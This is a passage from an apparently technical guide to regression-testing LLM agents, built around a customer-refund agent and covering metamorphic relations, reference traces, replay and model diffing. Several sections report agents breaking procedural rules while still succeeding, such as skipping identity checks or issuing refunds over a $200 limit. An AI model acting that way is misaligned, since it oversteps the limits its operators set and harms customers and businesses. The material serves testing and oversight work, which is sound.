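v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

S₀ is the state before the run, S_f and S′_f are the end states for the original and altered descriptions, and v is 1 if the agent met its goal and 0 otherwise.

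This version needs a program with the goal already written into it, and it also holds if both runs fail. The refund team can avoid the first problem by comparing the two end states directly. Both runs should leave the same refunds, for the same amounts, and the same escalations in the test database. The comparison should ignore details such as timestamps and reference numbers.

The end state doesn't show the order of the agent's steps, so the team also needs to compare required actions. For each run, it is enough to record which orders the agent refunded and for how much, whether it escalated, and whether a successful identity check came before any refund. Two runs satisfy an invariance relation if these records match.

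Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, making lighter and heavier changes to the task descriptions. The lighter changes replaced words with synonyms, varied date formats and reordered the customer's conditions. The heavier ones also added irrelevant details, paraphrased the request, or had the customer correct something partway through. Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate fell from 96.9% on the original descriptions to 88.1% with the heavier changes, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 88.8%. In customer support, agents sometimes closed tickets that they should have escalated, which is much like breaking the $200 rule.

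Each rate comes from 160 runs, so passes fell from 155 to 141. But those runs cover only 20 tasks, and a few fragile ones could account for much of the difference. The models are old, and the experiment compared wordings of a task rather than versions of an agent. Still, the experiment shows that agents can fail on a reworded request even when the test ignores how they phrase their replies.

### Turning a relation into a regression test

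A single violation doesn't show that the candidate is worse, because the baseline will violate some relations too. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends running the relations whenever the model or prompt changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate. For the refund agent, this could work as follows:

1. Write the source requests and their altered versions, check them, and store the pairs.
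2. Run the baseline and the candidate on the same pairs in the same period.
3. Calculate each version's violation rate, the share of pairs that break the relation.
4. Test whether the candidate's rate is higher, as for any difference in rates.

Suppose the baseline violates the paraphrase relation in 18 of 200 pairs and the candidate in 34. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is about 1.3%, which is reasonable evidence of a regression. The evidence would be weaker if the 200 pairs were ten paraphrases each of 20 requests, since those pairs wouldn't be independent.

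*Alteron* (2026) automates a similar procedure for programs that classify text. It creates a fixed set of validated pairs, stores the accepted version's results on them, and can block a new version that does worse. The results of each newly accepted version become the next baseline. For an agent, the baseline would need results from several runs per pair.

Repeated runs matter because randomness alone causes violations. If the agent escalates the original request with probability p₁ and the reworded one with probability p₂, two single runs disagree with probability:

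p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

| Escalates original | Escalates reworded | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 90% | 70% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |

In the first row, rewording has no effect, but 18% of the pairs still violate the relation. The team can measure this background rate by running the original request twice and counting how often the two runs disagree. The background rate is the same in the second row, so the other 16 points come from the rewording. If the agent escalates the original half the time, the violation rate is 50% whatever happens with the reworded request. In that case, it is better to run each request several times and compare the two escalation rates.

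A high background rate also increases the number of test runs needed. Detecting an increase from 1% to 11%, with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, takes about 92 pairs per version. Detecting an increase from 18% to 28% takes about 300, and each pair requires two runs.

Bhardwaj's rule for detecting a regression sets a tolerated violation rate, ε, and a margin, δ. The baseline's rate must be at most ε, and the candidate has regressed if its rate is above ε + δ. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, a candidate with a 14% violation rate would not count as a regression even if the baseline's rate was 1%. Comparing the two rates directly avoids this problem.

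### Violation rates in language models

Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH, a tool that runs 36 of their 191 relations, and used it for the largest study of this kind. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on 1,000 examples for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text.

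In 561,267 tests, the average failure rate was 18%, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Among the models, GPT-4 failed least often (14%) and Hermes 2 most often (21%). The relation with the 80% failure rate swaps two entities and expects the opposite answer. Cho and colleagues name it among the most effective relations, with a high failure rate and few false alarms. They add that LLMORPH may have counted some valid answers as failures, because two things can be related in more than one way.

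These were older models working on text tasks, and the study did not compare a baseline agent with a changed one. Cho and colleagues suggest using LLMORPH for regression testing, but the 18% is a failure rate and doesn't measure how many regressions the relations would detect. Bhardwaj's experiments don't measure this either. They included 750 trials for metamorphic analysis, but the paper gives no violation rates for them, and tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

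More recent models also vary widely in how stable their responses are. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science, mathematics and economics problems, each in its original form and seven variants, including a paraphrase, reordered facts, a longer version and a business setting. They scored each solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and counted a response as stable if the score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was stable in 79.6% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 27.0%.

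They conclude that larger models tend to be less robust, but the results in their table are mixed. Qwen3-30B was more stable than the larger Qwen3-235B, but the larger model was more stable in both the Hermes and gpt-oss families. They ran each form only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the instability is randomness. The score is a rough measure, because a solution can closely resemble the reference and still end with the wrong number. Although they call these models agents, none of the problems involved tools.

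For change B, the differences between model families may be more useful than the overall rates. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's average score by 0.17, while Qwen3-30B changed little under most of the alterations. A new model may therefore violate relations that the old one satisfied, so the team should rerun every relation after changing models, even those the baseline has never violated.

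### When the agent is wrong every time

Suppose that after change A the agent refunds $250 without involving a human whenever a customer asks. The team rewords the request ten ways, and the agent issues the refund each time. The paraphrase relation holds, although every run breaks the $200 rule.

The violation rate can fall as the agent gets worse. A baseline that escalates this request 90% of the time violates the paraphrase relation in 18% of pairs. The candidate never escalates and has no violations, so a team that looked only at the violation rate would conclude that change A had made the agent more reliable.

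A directional relation can detect the fault, but only if it is specific enough. The table below compares a single request at $150 and at $250, with everything else the same:

| Decision at $150 | Decision at $250 | Same decision when reworded | Escalation no less likely at $250 | Refund becomes escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Escalate | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Refund | Refund | Holds | Holds | Violated |
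| Escalate | Escalate | Holds | Holds | Violated |
| Escalate | Refund | Holds | Violated | Violated |

The second row shows the agent after change A. The weaker directional relation misses this change because the probability of escalating is zero at both amounts. The relation also misses an agent that sends every request to a human.

The stricter relation in the last column detects both faults, but it specifies the correct action at each amount, so it is equivalent to two property checks. Its practical advantage is that the team can turn any stored request for an eligible refund into a new test by changing only the amount. If the decision doesn't change as it should, the agent is mishandling the amount rather than something else about the customer.

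The test amounts also matter. An agent whose limit had shifted to $240 would still refund $150 and escalate $250, satisfying the relation, but it would also wrongly refund $230. Testing $200 and $200.01 would expose the error.

LLMORPH's results suggest that consistent errors are common. Cho and colleagues had correct labels for their source inputs, so they could compare the relations with an ordinary test:

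| Answer to source input | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 11% |
| Wrong | 27% | 10% |

The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those cases (27 of 37 percentage points), so the errors went undetected. For GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models, about four-fifths of the wrong answers went undetected (21 of 26 points). Some of the "wrong" answers were probably acceptable, since the labels allowed only one answer where several could be right. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was correct but the relation failed, which often means the altered input exposed an error an ordinary test would have missed.

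De Zarzà and colleagues also found that stability and quality can diverge. Qwen3-30B was the most stable model but scored only 0.51 for similarity to the reference solutions. Hermes-4-70B had the highest score, 0.67, but was stable in only about half the cases.

### Changes that alter the meaning

Some violations are false alarms because the altered input no longer means the same thing. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% isn't the share among all violations, where relations that failed often count for more. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

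The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMORPH used a language model to score how similar two answers were, and the model sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a phrase that meant the same thing. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no such errors because it has only three possible answers. This is another reason to compare the refund agent's actions, which a program can match exactly.

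Repeating a test doesn't remove false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failing tests until each had ten runs, and 28% failed every time. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad alteration. This makes sense, because a model that interprets both messages correctly will keep giving different answers if the alteration changed the request.

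Bad pairs can also distort a comparison between versions, even when both versions run on the same pairs. Suppose a paraphrase accidentally changes "I want my money back" to "I want to return this", which could mean an exchange. The baseline ignores the difference and refunds both customers, while a more careful candidate refunds the first and asks the second what she wants. The candidate's violation rate goes up because it correctly treated the two requests differently.

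Small additions to a refund request need the same care. "I'm moving house next week" is irrelevant, but "my sister bought it for me" makes it unclear who owns the order. An angry message that threatens legal action may justify sending the case to a human. De Zarzà and colleagues tested one alteration of this kind, which added contrasts with other scenarios or common misconceptions. It lowered every model's average score by between 0.09 and 0.45. They acknowledge that the alteration doesn't strictly preserve meaning, so the drops are evidence about the effect of misleading context rather than about invariance.

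Directional relations can give the wrong expected result if the altered case is impossible. If the team raises a refund request from $150 to $250 but the coat cost $180, the agent should refuse, and the expected escalation would be a mistake. The generator has to change the order record along with the message. For such cases, *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) separately measures how badly the outputs break the relation and how far the altered input lies outside the conditions under which the relation applies. It attributes the violation to the model only when the violation is large and the input is within those conditions.

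The refund team can do something similar by storing each request as a list of facts, such as the item, price, delivery date and what the customer wants. After a language model rewords the message, a person or a second model lists the facts again without seeing the original, and the team discards any pair whose lists don't match. Someone should still read a sample, since the second model may miss a change in meaning that the first one introduced. If a simulated customer carries on the conversation, the check has to cover the whole exchange, because two conversations that start with equivalent messages can diverge when the simulated customer gives an order number in one and omits it in the other.

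The relations also need checking, especially if a language model proposed them. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT suggested relations for nine systems. Some were correct, but many were vague, unjustified or wrong. They recommend having experts review suggested relations and testing them against specifications and existing tests. They also warn that relations that are too weak miss faults and ones that are too strong raise false alarms. As with generated property checks, running a new relation on the baseline first can reveal that it is too strong. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations specific to the system, which is few enough for a team to check this way.

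Even a valid relation can leave a result unclear until the team settles the policy. Gupta's list includes splitting one request into several, which should leave the outcome unchanged. The customer with two $130 chairs could ask for both refunds in one message or in separate messages. The relation would catch a candidate that escalates the joint request but pays both refunds when they are requested separately. But it also holds if the agent escalates in both cases or pays the refunds in both cases, and the team can't tell which of those is a regression until someone decides what the $200 limit covers.

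## Comparing runs with recorded reference traces

A reference trace is a recorded run that a person has read and approved, and the team compares new runs with it. For a customer who wants $45 back for a broken lamp, the approved run might call `lookup_order`, then `verify_identity`, then `issue_refund`. This comparison can catch an agent that is wrong every time, which a metamorphic relation can miss because it compares the agent's runs only with each other.

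### From a recording to a comparison

The procedure for the refund agent would be:

1. Run the baseline several times on each case, starting from the same test database, and keep the full traces.
2. Have someone who knows the policy read a trace and approve it.
3. Remove volatile fields, such as timestamps, session numbers and refund reference numbers, which differ in every run.
4. Turn each step into a typed action, such as "refund, order 1, $45, succeeded".
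5. Run the candidate on the same case and align its actions with the approved ones.
6. Classify each difference as a valid alternative, a broken rule, or a case that the policy doesn't settle.

Removing too much in step 3 can hide faults. If the team deletes all order numbers, a refund on the wrong order looks the same as one on the right order. Replacing each number with the same label, such as "order 1", wherever it appears is safer. Delivery dates also need care. A coat that arrived 20 days before the recording is past the 30-day limit two weeks later, so the test has to set the agent's clock to the recording date or shift the delivery dates to match the current date.

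*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceProbe, a tool that carries out steps 4 to 6 for coding agents. It sorts actions into nine types, such as reading a file, searching or running a command. It also records each action's target, such as a file path, and uses fixed rules rather than a model judge to label the action's effect, for example as "failed" or "reverted".

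TraceProbe aligns two runs by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest list of matching actions that occurs in both runs in the same order. With L(i, j) as its length for the first i actions of one run and the first j of the other:

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if actions i and j match

L(i, j) = max(L(i − 1, j), L(i, j − 1)) otherwise

Two actions match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible, so a failed `verify_identity` call wouldn't match a successful one. If the candidate looks up the lamp order, refunds it and only then verifies the customer, the alignment pairs just two of the three actions. TraceProbe groups neighboring actions that are unmatched or out of order into "divergence spans", which show a reviewer where the runs differ.

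### How closely a run has to match

The team also has to decide how much difference to allow. These are the usual rules:

- **Exact sequence:** the same calls in the same order, with nothing added.
- **Any order:** the same calls, the same number of times, in any order.
- **Required subset:** every approved call must appear, but the agent may make others.
- **Partial order:** as for the required subset, but some calls must come before others. Here, the lookup and the identity check must both come before the refund.
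- **End state:** only the final database has to match.

For the lamp, they give these results:

| Candidate's calls | Acceptable? | Exact sequence | Any order | Required subset | Partial order | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, verify, refund | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Verify, look up, refund | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Look up twice, verify, refund | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
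| Look up, refund, verify | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Look up, refund | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Look up, verify, refund twice | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Exact matching rejects all three bad runs, but also two good ones. No single rule classifies all six runs correctly, but requiring a run to match both the partial order and the end state does. The order rule catches the late and missing identity checks, and the end-state rule catches the second refund.

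*AuditKIT* (2026) stores a partial order as a list of groups. In the lamp example, `lookup_order` and `verify_identity` would form the first group and `issue_refund` the second. An empty list means that the agent should call no tools, as when a customer only says "Hello". If the recorder couldn't capture tool calls, *AuditKIT* leaves the run ungraded, because a logging fault would otherwise look like an agent that correctly called no tools.

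Red Hat compares the set of tools the agent used with an expected set. A set doesn't record repeated calls, so this comparison would pass the double refund. It would also pass a refund of $450 instead of $45, because it covers only tool names. A test has to compare amounts and order numbers separately.

### The cost of strictness

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives example code for the strictest rule: its 2026 edition compares the agent's tool sequence with an approved one and fails the test if they differ. Suppose the refund baseline follows the approved path in 70% of runs and reaches the right result by other valid paths in the rest. If the team tests an identical copy of it on ten independent cases, once each, the chance of at least one mismatch is:

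1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

To bring this false-alarm rate down to 5%, the agent would have to follow the approved path in 99.5% of runs.

Repeating each case helps less than it might seem. Red Hat's example runs each query eight times and requires the agent to choose the right tools in at least 85% of runs, which means at least seven of the eight. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time would fail this test 19% of the time, and one that chooses correctly 75% of the time would pass it 37% of the time.

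The team can also compare how often each version follows the approved path. Detecting a drop from 70% to 50%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, takes about 99 runs per version. But such a drop only shows that the candidate behaves differently. It may simply verify the customer before looking up the order in more runs.

### Accepting several traces

A team can reduce false alarms by approving more than one path per case. If three approved paths cover 97% of the baseline's runs on each case, the chance of at least one false alarm across ten cases falls from 97% to 26%. The remaining alarms come from rare paths, which someone has to read and either approve or reject.

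In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) automate part of this. Their program merges two to ten passing runs into a graph whose nodes are the states the agent reached. A state is essential if every path from the start to a successful end goes through it. A new run passes if it reaches all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right place, whatever else it does.

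The program was trained on three runs of an agent that operated a code editor, then tested on 25 more. It correctly identified all 14 failures and all 11 successes, while the agent's own reports were right 82% of the time. The test was small, and most of the failures came from the same missing editor extension.

Three runs are also too few to reliably show which steps are essential. A step that the baseline takes in 90% of runs appears in all three 73% of the time, so the program could easily classify a common but optional step as required. If the refund baseline happened to offer a replacement in all three runs, a candidate that refunded the lamp immediately would fail.

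Merging can also have the opposite effect and make a required step look optional. Suppose a team used tool names as the states and merged two approved runs that both end in a refund. One run looks up the order and then verifies the customer, and the other verifies the customer first. The merged graph would contain a path from the start to `lookup_order` and then directly to `issue_refund`, although neither run took it. Because this path skips the identity check, the program would treat the check as optional. To prevent this, the team would need to define states by everything the agent has done so far, or keep the identity rule as a separate property check.

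### Replaying recorded tool results

A recording can also supply the tool results for a new run. The agent calls `lookup_order` as usual, but a program returns the stored result instead of querying the shop. This removes variation in the tool results and prevents the test from accidentally issuing real refunds.

The method stops working when the candidate makes a call that isn't in the recording. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) finds stored results by the tool's name and exact arguments. If the baseline looked up the lamp by order number and the candidate looks it up by email address, the system has no stored result to return. In its strict mode, it stops with an error at the first event that differs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes different queries, and that the test needs an explicit rule for unmatched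 calls.

For the refund agent, the best rule is usually to answer tool calls from a working test database. Returning an error is safe but leaves the rest of the run untested, and marking the run as a failure would penalize a valid lookup. A database also reflects changes the agent makes. If the agent looks up an order again after refunding it, a store of recorded results that matches calls only on name and arguments may return the old result, which shows no refund.

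Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a recording stops applying when the model changes. Gonuguntla stopped coding agents partway through their tasks, rebuilt the environment, and continued each run with either the same model or another one. The two models were a smaller and a larger version of Qwen3.

| Model that continued, after an early stop | First action differed from the recording | Remaining recorded steps still valid |
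|---|---|---|
| Small, then small again | 35% | 27% |
| Small, then large | 74% | 3% |
| Large, then large again | 6% | 74% |
| Large, then small | 77% | 8% |

When the switch came later in the task, 34% to 39% of the remaining steps were still valid. The comparison checked the exact text of commands, so some differences may be trivial. A refund agent with four tools also has fewer ways to diverge than an agent that can type any command. Even so, if a team gave the new model in change B only recorded results, it would probably run out of usable results early in many conversations.

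Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own recorded run on the same task. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. There were so few of these cases because these models solved at most 3% of the tasks in the original runs.

A replay can differ from the original run even when nothing has changed. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps. With the declared settings restored, only 42 replays matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When the random-number generator was also reset before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset were in the printed output. But in one case, the same call returned matching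 responses while changing the database rows differently, which comparing only tool results would not have revealed.

A hosted model's output can vary between runs in ways the team can't control. So *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, doesn't guarantee exact replay of hosted models, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones.

Replay is better suited to testing a change in a tool's code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision, then lets the developer choose which to run live. In one of its six test incidents, an agent bases the size of a refund on the order number. The test sends the model's recorded request to the new version of the refund tool and checks whether the tool now blocks the payment. In all six incidents, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on the corrected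 one.

Such a test is useful only if the part whose behavior may have changed runs live. Chawla and Koul made 192 altered copies of the corrected tools, each with one small change. Tests that ran the tool live detected 51 of them, including every copy that let the unsafe action through. Tests that replayed every step detected none, because the altered code never ran. With changes A and B, the model's decisions may change, so the model has to run live.

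Their program raises an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording. It doesn't detect steps that occur in a different order if the counts still match, so a test for an identity check that happens too late still needs a separate rule about order.

### AgentAssay's claim of zero-cost testing

Bhardwaj claims that AgentAssay can eliminate the cost of a regression check by analyzing stored traces. In the experiments, the full system made no new agent runs and had a reported power of 0.94, while 100 ordinary pass-or-fail runs had a reported power of zero.

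But stored traces of the baseline can't show what the candidate will do. After change A, every old trace still comes from an agent that never read the added sentence. Bhardwaj concedes this in the theorem that supports the method, which excludes comparisons between versions in general because the new version's traces may not exist yet. Bhardwaj also acknowledges in the discussion of limitations that testing a candidate always requires some live runs. The paper's worked example still costs $11.10 per check because 15 of its 50 scenarios need live runs.

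The experiment's zero cost figure excludes the cost of producing the traces. Every run passed, so the reported power measured sensitivity to differences other than passing or failing, such as the length of a run or its mix of tools, and isn't evidence that the system catches regressions.

Stored traces can reduce the number of live runs a team needs. A team can apply a new property check to old runs to see whether the baseline broke the rule in any of them. It can also reuse the baseline's results and run only the candidate, which Bhardwaj says halves the number of live runs, provided that the model behind the baseline hasn't changed since. The paper also lists metamorphic relations as needing no new runs, but checking them requires stored runs of both the original and the altered request, and customers seldom send the same request in two versions.

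### Differences between runs that both succeed

Shu and colleagues used TraceProbe on 2,500 runs, covering 500 programming tasks and five combinations of model and surrounding code. In one task, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found the fix in 10 steps without a failed action. OpenCode with GLM-5 also solved the task, but it took 49 steps and its actions failed repeatedly.

The same kind of difference appears in the totals. In OpenCode, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 solved almost the same share of tasks:

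| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Median steps per task | 17 | 33 |
| Median share of actions that failed | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Median share of actions spent reading or searching files outside the known fix | 10.2% | 18.1% |

A team that changed models in a similar way would see no regression in the pass rate, even though the new agent takes about twice as many steps. The extra steps may matter for cost and waiting time.

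Changing the surrounding code had a much larger effect with GPT-5.4 than with Opus 4.6. Two agents worked in noticeably different files in 93% of comparisons with GPT-5.4, compared with 19% for a similar change with Opus 4.6.

The choice of reference affected some ratings more than others. When Shu and colleagues used the shortest successful run for each task as the reference instead, the rating for file choice changed in fewer than 1% of comparisons, while the rating for rewrites and repeated failures changed in 22%. Their ratings measure distance from one particular run rather than quality, and no human reviewers checked them. Unusual paths are also weak evidence of failure. Long stretches of searching without an edit or a test occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones.

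Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, analyzed about 154,000 coding runs and compared the code at each step with several verified fixes:

D(t) = the smallest value, over all verified fixes F, of 1 − |C(t) ∩ F| / |F|

C(t) is the set of changes the agent has made by time t. D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the code contains a complete verified fix. If D rises above its lowest value so far, the agent has undone useful work. Models with similar pass rates differed in how much they backtracked, edited and tested. Like the required-subset rule, the measure ignores extra changes. D can also be high for a correct fix that nobody has recorded.

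### Grading the path or only the result

Anthropic found that checking for fixed sequences of tool calls was too rigid, and recommends that teams usually "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give similar advice from Google in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They recommend strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution, such as whether an agent searched the web when asked about today's weather, but advise against requiring a fixed sequence of tools for complex tasks.

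The opposing argument is that an agent can break rules and still reach the correct result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench and found that the model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such runs "corrupt successes". According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), *Beyond Task Completion* found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on the earlier τ-bench.

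These percentages combine serious and trivial violations. The most common violation in *Willful Disobedience* was sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which would rarely harm a customer. Skipping an identity check is much worse, even if the customer turns out to be genuine.

Developers who favor grading an agent's results also check some of its steps. Anthropic's own example of a refund test requires calls to `verify_identity`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`, as well as the right final state. It doesn't specify the order of the calls, so it would pass an agent that verified the customer after issuing the refund.

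The refund policy requires verification "before any account action", so the sequence of those steps is part of correct behavior. The policy doesn't require the agent to look up the order before verifying the customer, so a test shouldn't require that either. Property checks can already enforce the sequence rules that the team has written down. Reference traces are more useful for noticing changes that no rule covers, such as a candidate that looks up the same order six times. Such a difference should usually lead someone to read the run, not automatically block a release.

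### Mistakes in approved traces

Like checks inferred from the baseline's behavior, a reference trace preserves the baseline's mistakes, so a candidate that corrects one will fail the test.

Approving every run that ends well would create many such references. In *Willful Disobedience*, it would have meant approving the 48 runs that broke a rule. The team should run its property checks on each trace before anyone approves it, and the reviewer should compare the trace with the policy rather than with the agent's usual behavior. For each task, Anthropic recommends keeping a known solution that passes every check, to show that the task is possible and the checks work. An approved trace can serve this purpose too.

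Updating the references carries a similar risk. Suppose change A alters 60 of 200 runs, mostly because the agent no longer offers replacements. A reviewer checks a few, finds the changes harmless, and re-records all 60. In one of the unchecked runs, the agent now refunds the $260 coat without involving a human. The suite then accepts the unauthorized refund and fails any later version that correctly escalates.

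Grouping the differences by type before approving them is safer. A reviewer can read a sample of the runs where the only difference is a dropped question, but should read every run in which a refund appeared, disappeared or replaced an escalation. The team should keep the old trace, with a note of who approved its replacement and why.

Gradual changes can go unnoticed even if somebody reviews each update. The example code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also fails a run that uses over 20% more tokens than its reference. If each release uses 15% more tokens than the last and the team re-records the reference after each one, every release passes, but after five releases the agent uses about twice as many tokens as it did at first (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Also comparing each candidate with the original reference would reveal the increase.

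Red Hat suggests making the agent's author responsible for the expected results and reviewing them whenever the tools, prompt or model changes. It also warns that the expected results go out of date faster than they add value if a team adds tools every week and often rewrites its prompts. Such a team should wait until the agent is more stable before building a large collection of reference traces.

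## Finding unanticipated differences between two versions

Suppose that after change B the refund agent still makes every decision correctly but has started to apologize at length. The baseline wrote "Sorry about the lamp", while the candidate spends three sentences apologizing for the inconvenience. Its replies stay under the 80-word limit, it calls the right tools in the right order, and its decisions don't change when a customer rewords a request. Every test passes because nobody thought to write one for long apologies. A comparison with reference traces won't reveal the change either if it covers only actions.

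Behavioral diffing can find unanticipated changes. Researchers usually call it model diffing, and most of their work so far compares the two models' internals, according to *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum. A team that can only reach its model through an API has to compare outputs instead. Detectors for undisclosed changes also compare outputs, but they only show that the outputs have changed, while diffing aims to describe how.

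### From paired responses to a tested hypothesis

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used this procedure:

1. Send the same 1,000 prompts to both models and save one response from each.
2. Show a language model each prompt with its two responses, and ask for a list of differences, such as "Model B apologizes more".
3. Replace the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder, so that descriptions of the same behavior look alike whichever model they refer to. Convert each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and cluster the descriptions whose numbers are close.
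4. Have a language model summarize each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "apologizes at length".
5. Restore the names and count which model the descriptions in the cluster refer to. Discard the cluster if fewer than 65% refer to the same one.
6. Give a model judge the hypothesis and each pair of responses in random order, without revealing which model wrote which. The judge picks the response that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. Discard any hypothesis that these verdicts contradict.
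7. Repeat the judging on 500 new prompts.

The last step is needed because a language model asked to find differences will nearly always report some, and a pattern in one set of responses may be due to chance. The hypothesis must also be specific enough to test. A prompt in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) requires each hypothesis to describe the kind of input and the expected response. For the refund agent, "apologizes for more than one sentence when an item arrived damaged" is easier to check than "is more apologetic".

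Kempf and colleagues calculate two numbers from the 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks either response, and accuracy is the share of those picks that point to the expected model:

frequency = (right + wrong) / n

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

Suppose the judge picks a response for the apology hypothesis in 210 of 500 refund conversations, and 195 of those picks are the candidate's. The frequency is 42%, and the accuracy is 93%, where random picks would average 50%.

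Some earlier work combined the two numbers into a single score, (right − wrong) / n. Kempf and colleagues show that this can give very different behaviors the same score. A behavior that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The first might be an uncommon but serious fault, while the second is barely a difference.

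### Results on three pairs of models

Kempf and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and compared three pairs of models.

In the first pair, one copy of a small Qwen model had extra training on risky financial advice, which is known to make models harmful in other areas too. The pipeline produced the hypothesis that this copy "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 pairs. The pipeline also detected that this copy's answers were much shorter, and a token count confirmed this, with an average of 68 tokens compared with 496 for the other copy.

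In the second pair, one copy of a Gemma model had learned to assume that the user is a woman. The pipeline missed this, but it did report shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, which were real side effects of the training. When Kempf and colleagues then looked for the assumption directly, it appeared in answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those, fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user.

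The third pair is the most like change B, because it compares two ordinary releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The pipeline found several undocumented changes in style. The newer preview was less conversational than the stable version and used more headings and tables. A direct count showed that the share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. However, the hypotheses were only 63% accurate on average, compared with more than 87% for the specially trained models. Many of the reported differences were therefore weak, and a team comparing two releases should expect to discard many of them.

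### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates another model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable things, such as harmful advice or table formatting. Kempf and colleagues used one to compare two models by passing both models' responses through a third, Llama 3.3 70B, and recording which features became active. Features that were active much more often for one model's responses became hypotheses about how the two models differ. This works for closed models because it requires access only to the third model's internals.

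The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, and differed mainly in the kind of description they produced. The simpler pipeline reported that the Gemini preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The autoencoder method was more accurate on the Gemini pair (72% against 63%) and explicitly identified the increase in mathematical notation. But it missed both the drastic shortening of the Qwen model's answers and the assumption about gender.

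The simpler pipeline is the better starting point for the refund team. It doesn't need access to model internals, and a support manager can act on a description like "apologizes at length" more easily than on a list of characteristic words.

### Controlling false discoveries

A diffing run may produce more than a hundred hypotheses. If the versions were identical and the team tested 135 hypotheses, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, about seven would pass by chance.

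Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a stricter procedure in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group the prompts by topic. For each topic, a language model reads 20 responses from each version and writes one hypothesis about how the versions differ. A judge then sees the hypothesis and a single response to a held-out prompt from the same topic, without knowing which version produced it. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the first version. The ratings give an AUC, here the chance that a response from the first version gets a higher rating than one from the second. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test on the ratings gives a p-value.

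They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With M hypotheses, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) × 0.05

That hypothesis and all those before it count as validated. On average, at most about 5% of the validated hypotheses should be false. The Holm-Bonferroni correction described earlier is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. The looser standard suits a list that a person will read, because a few mistakes waste time but don't block a release.

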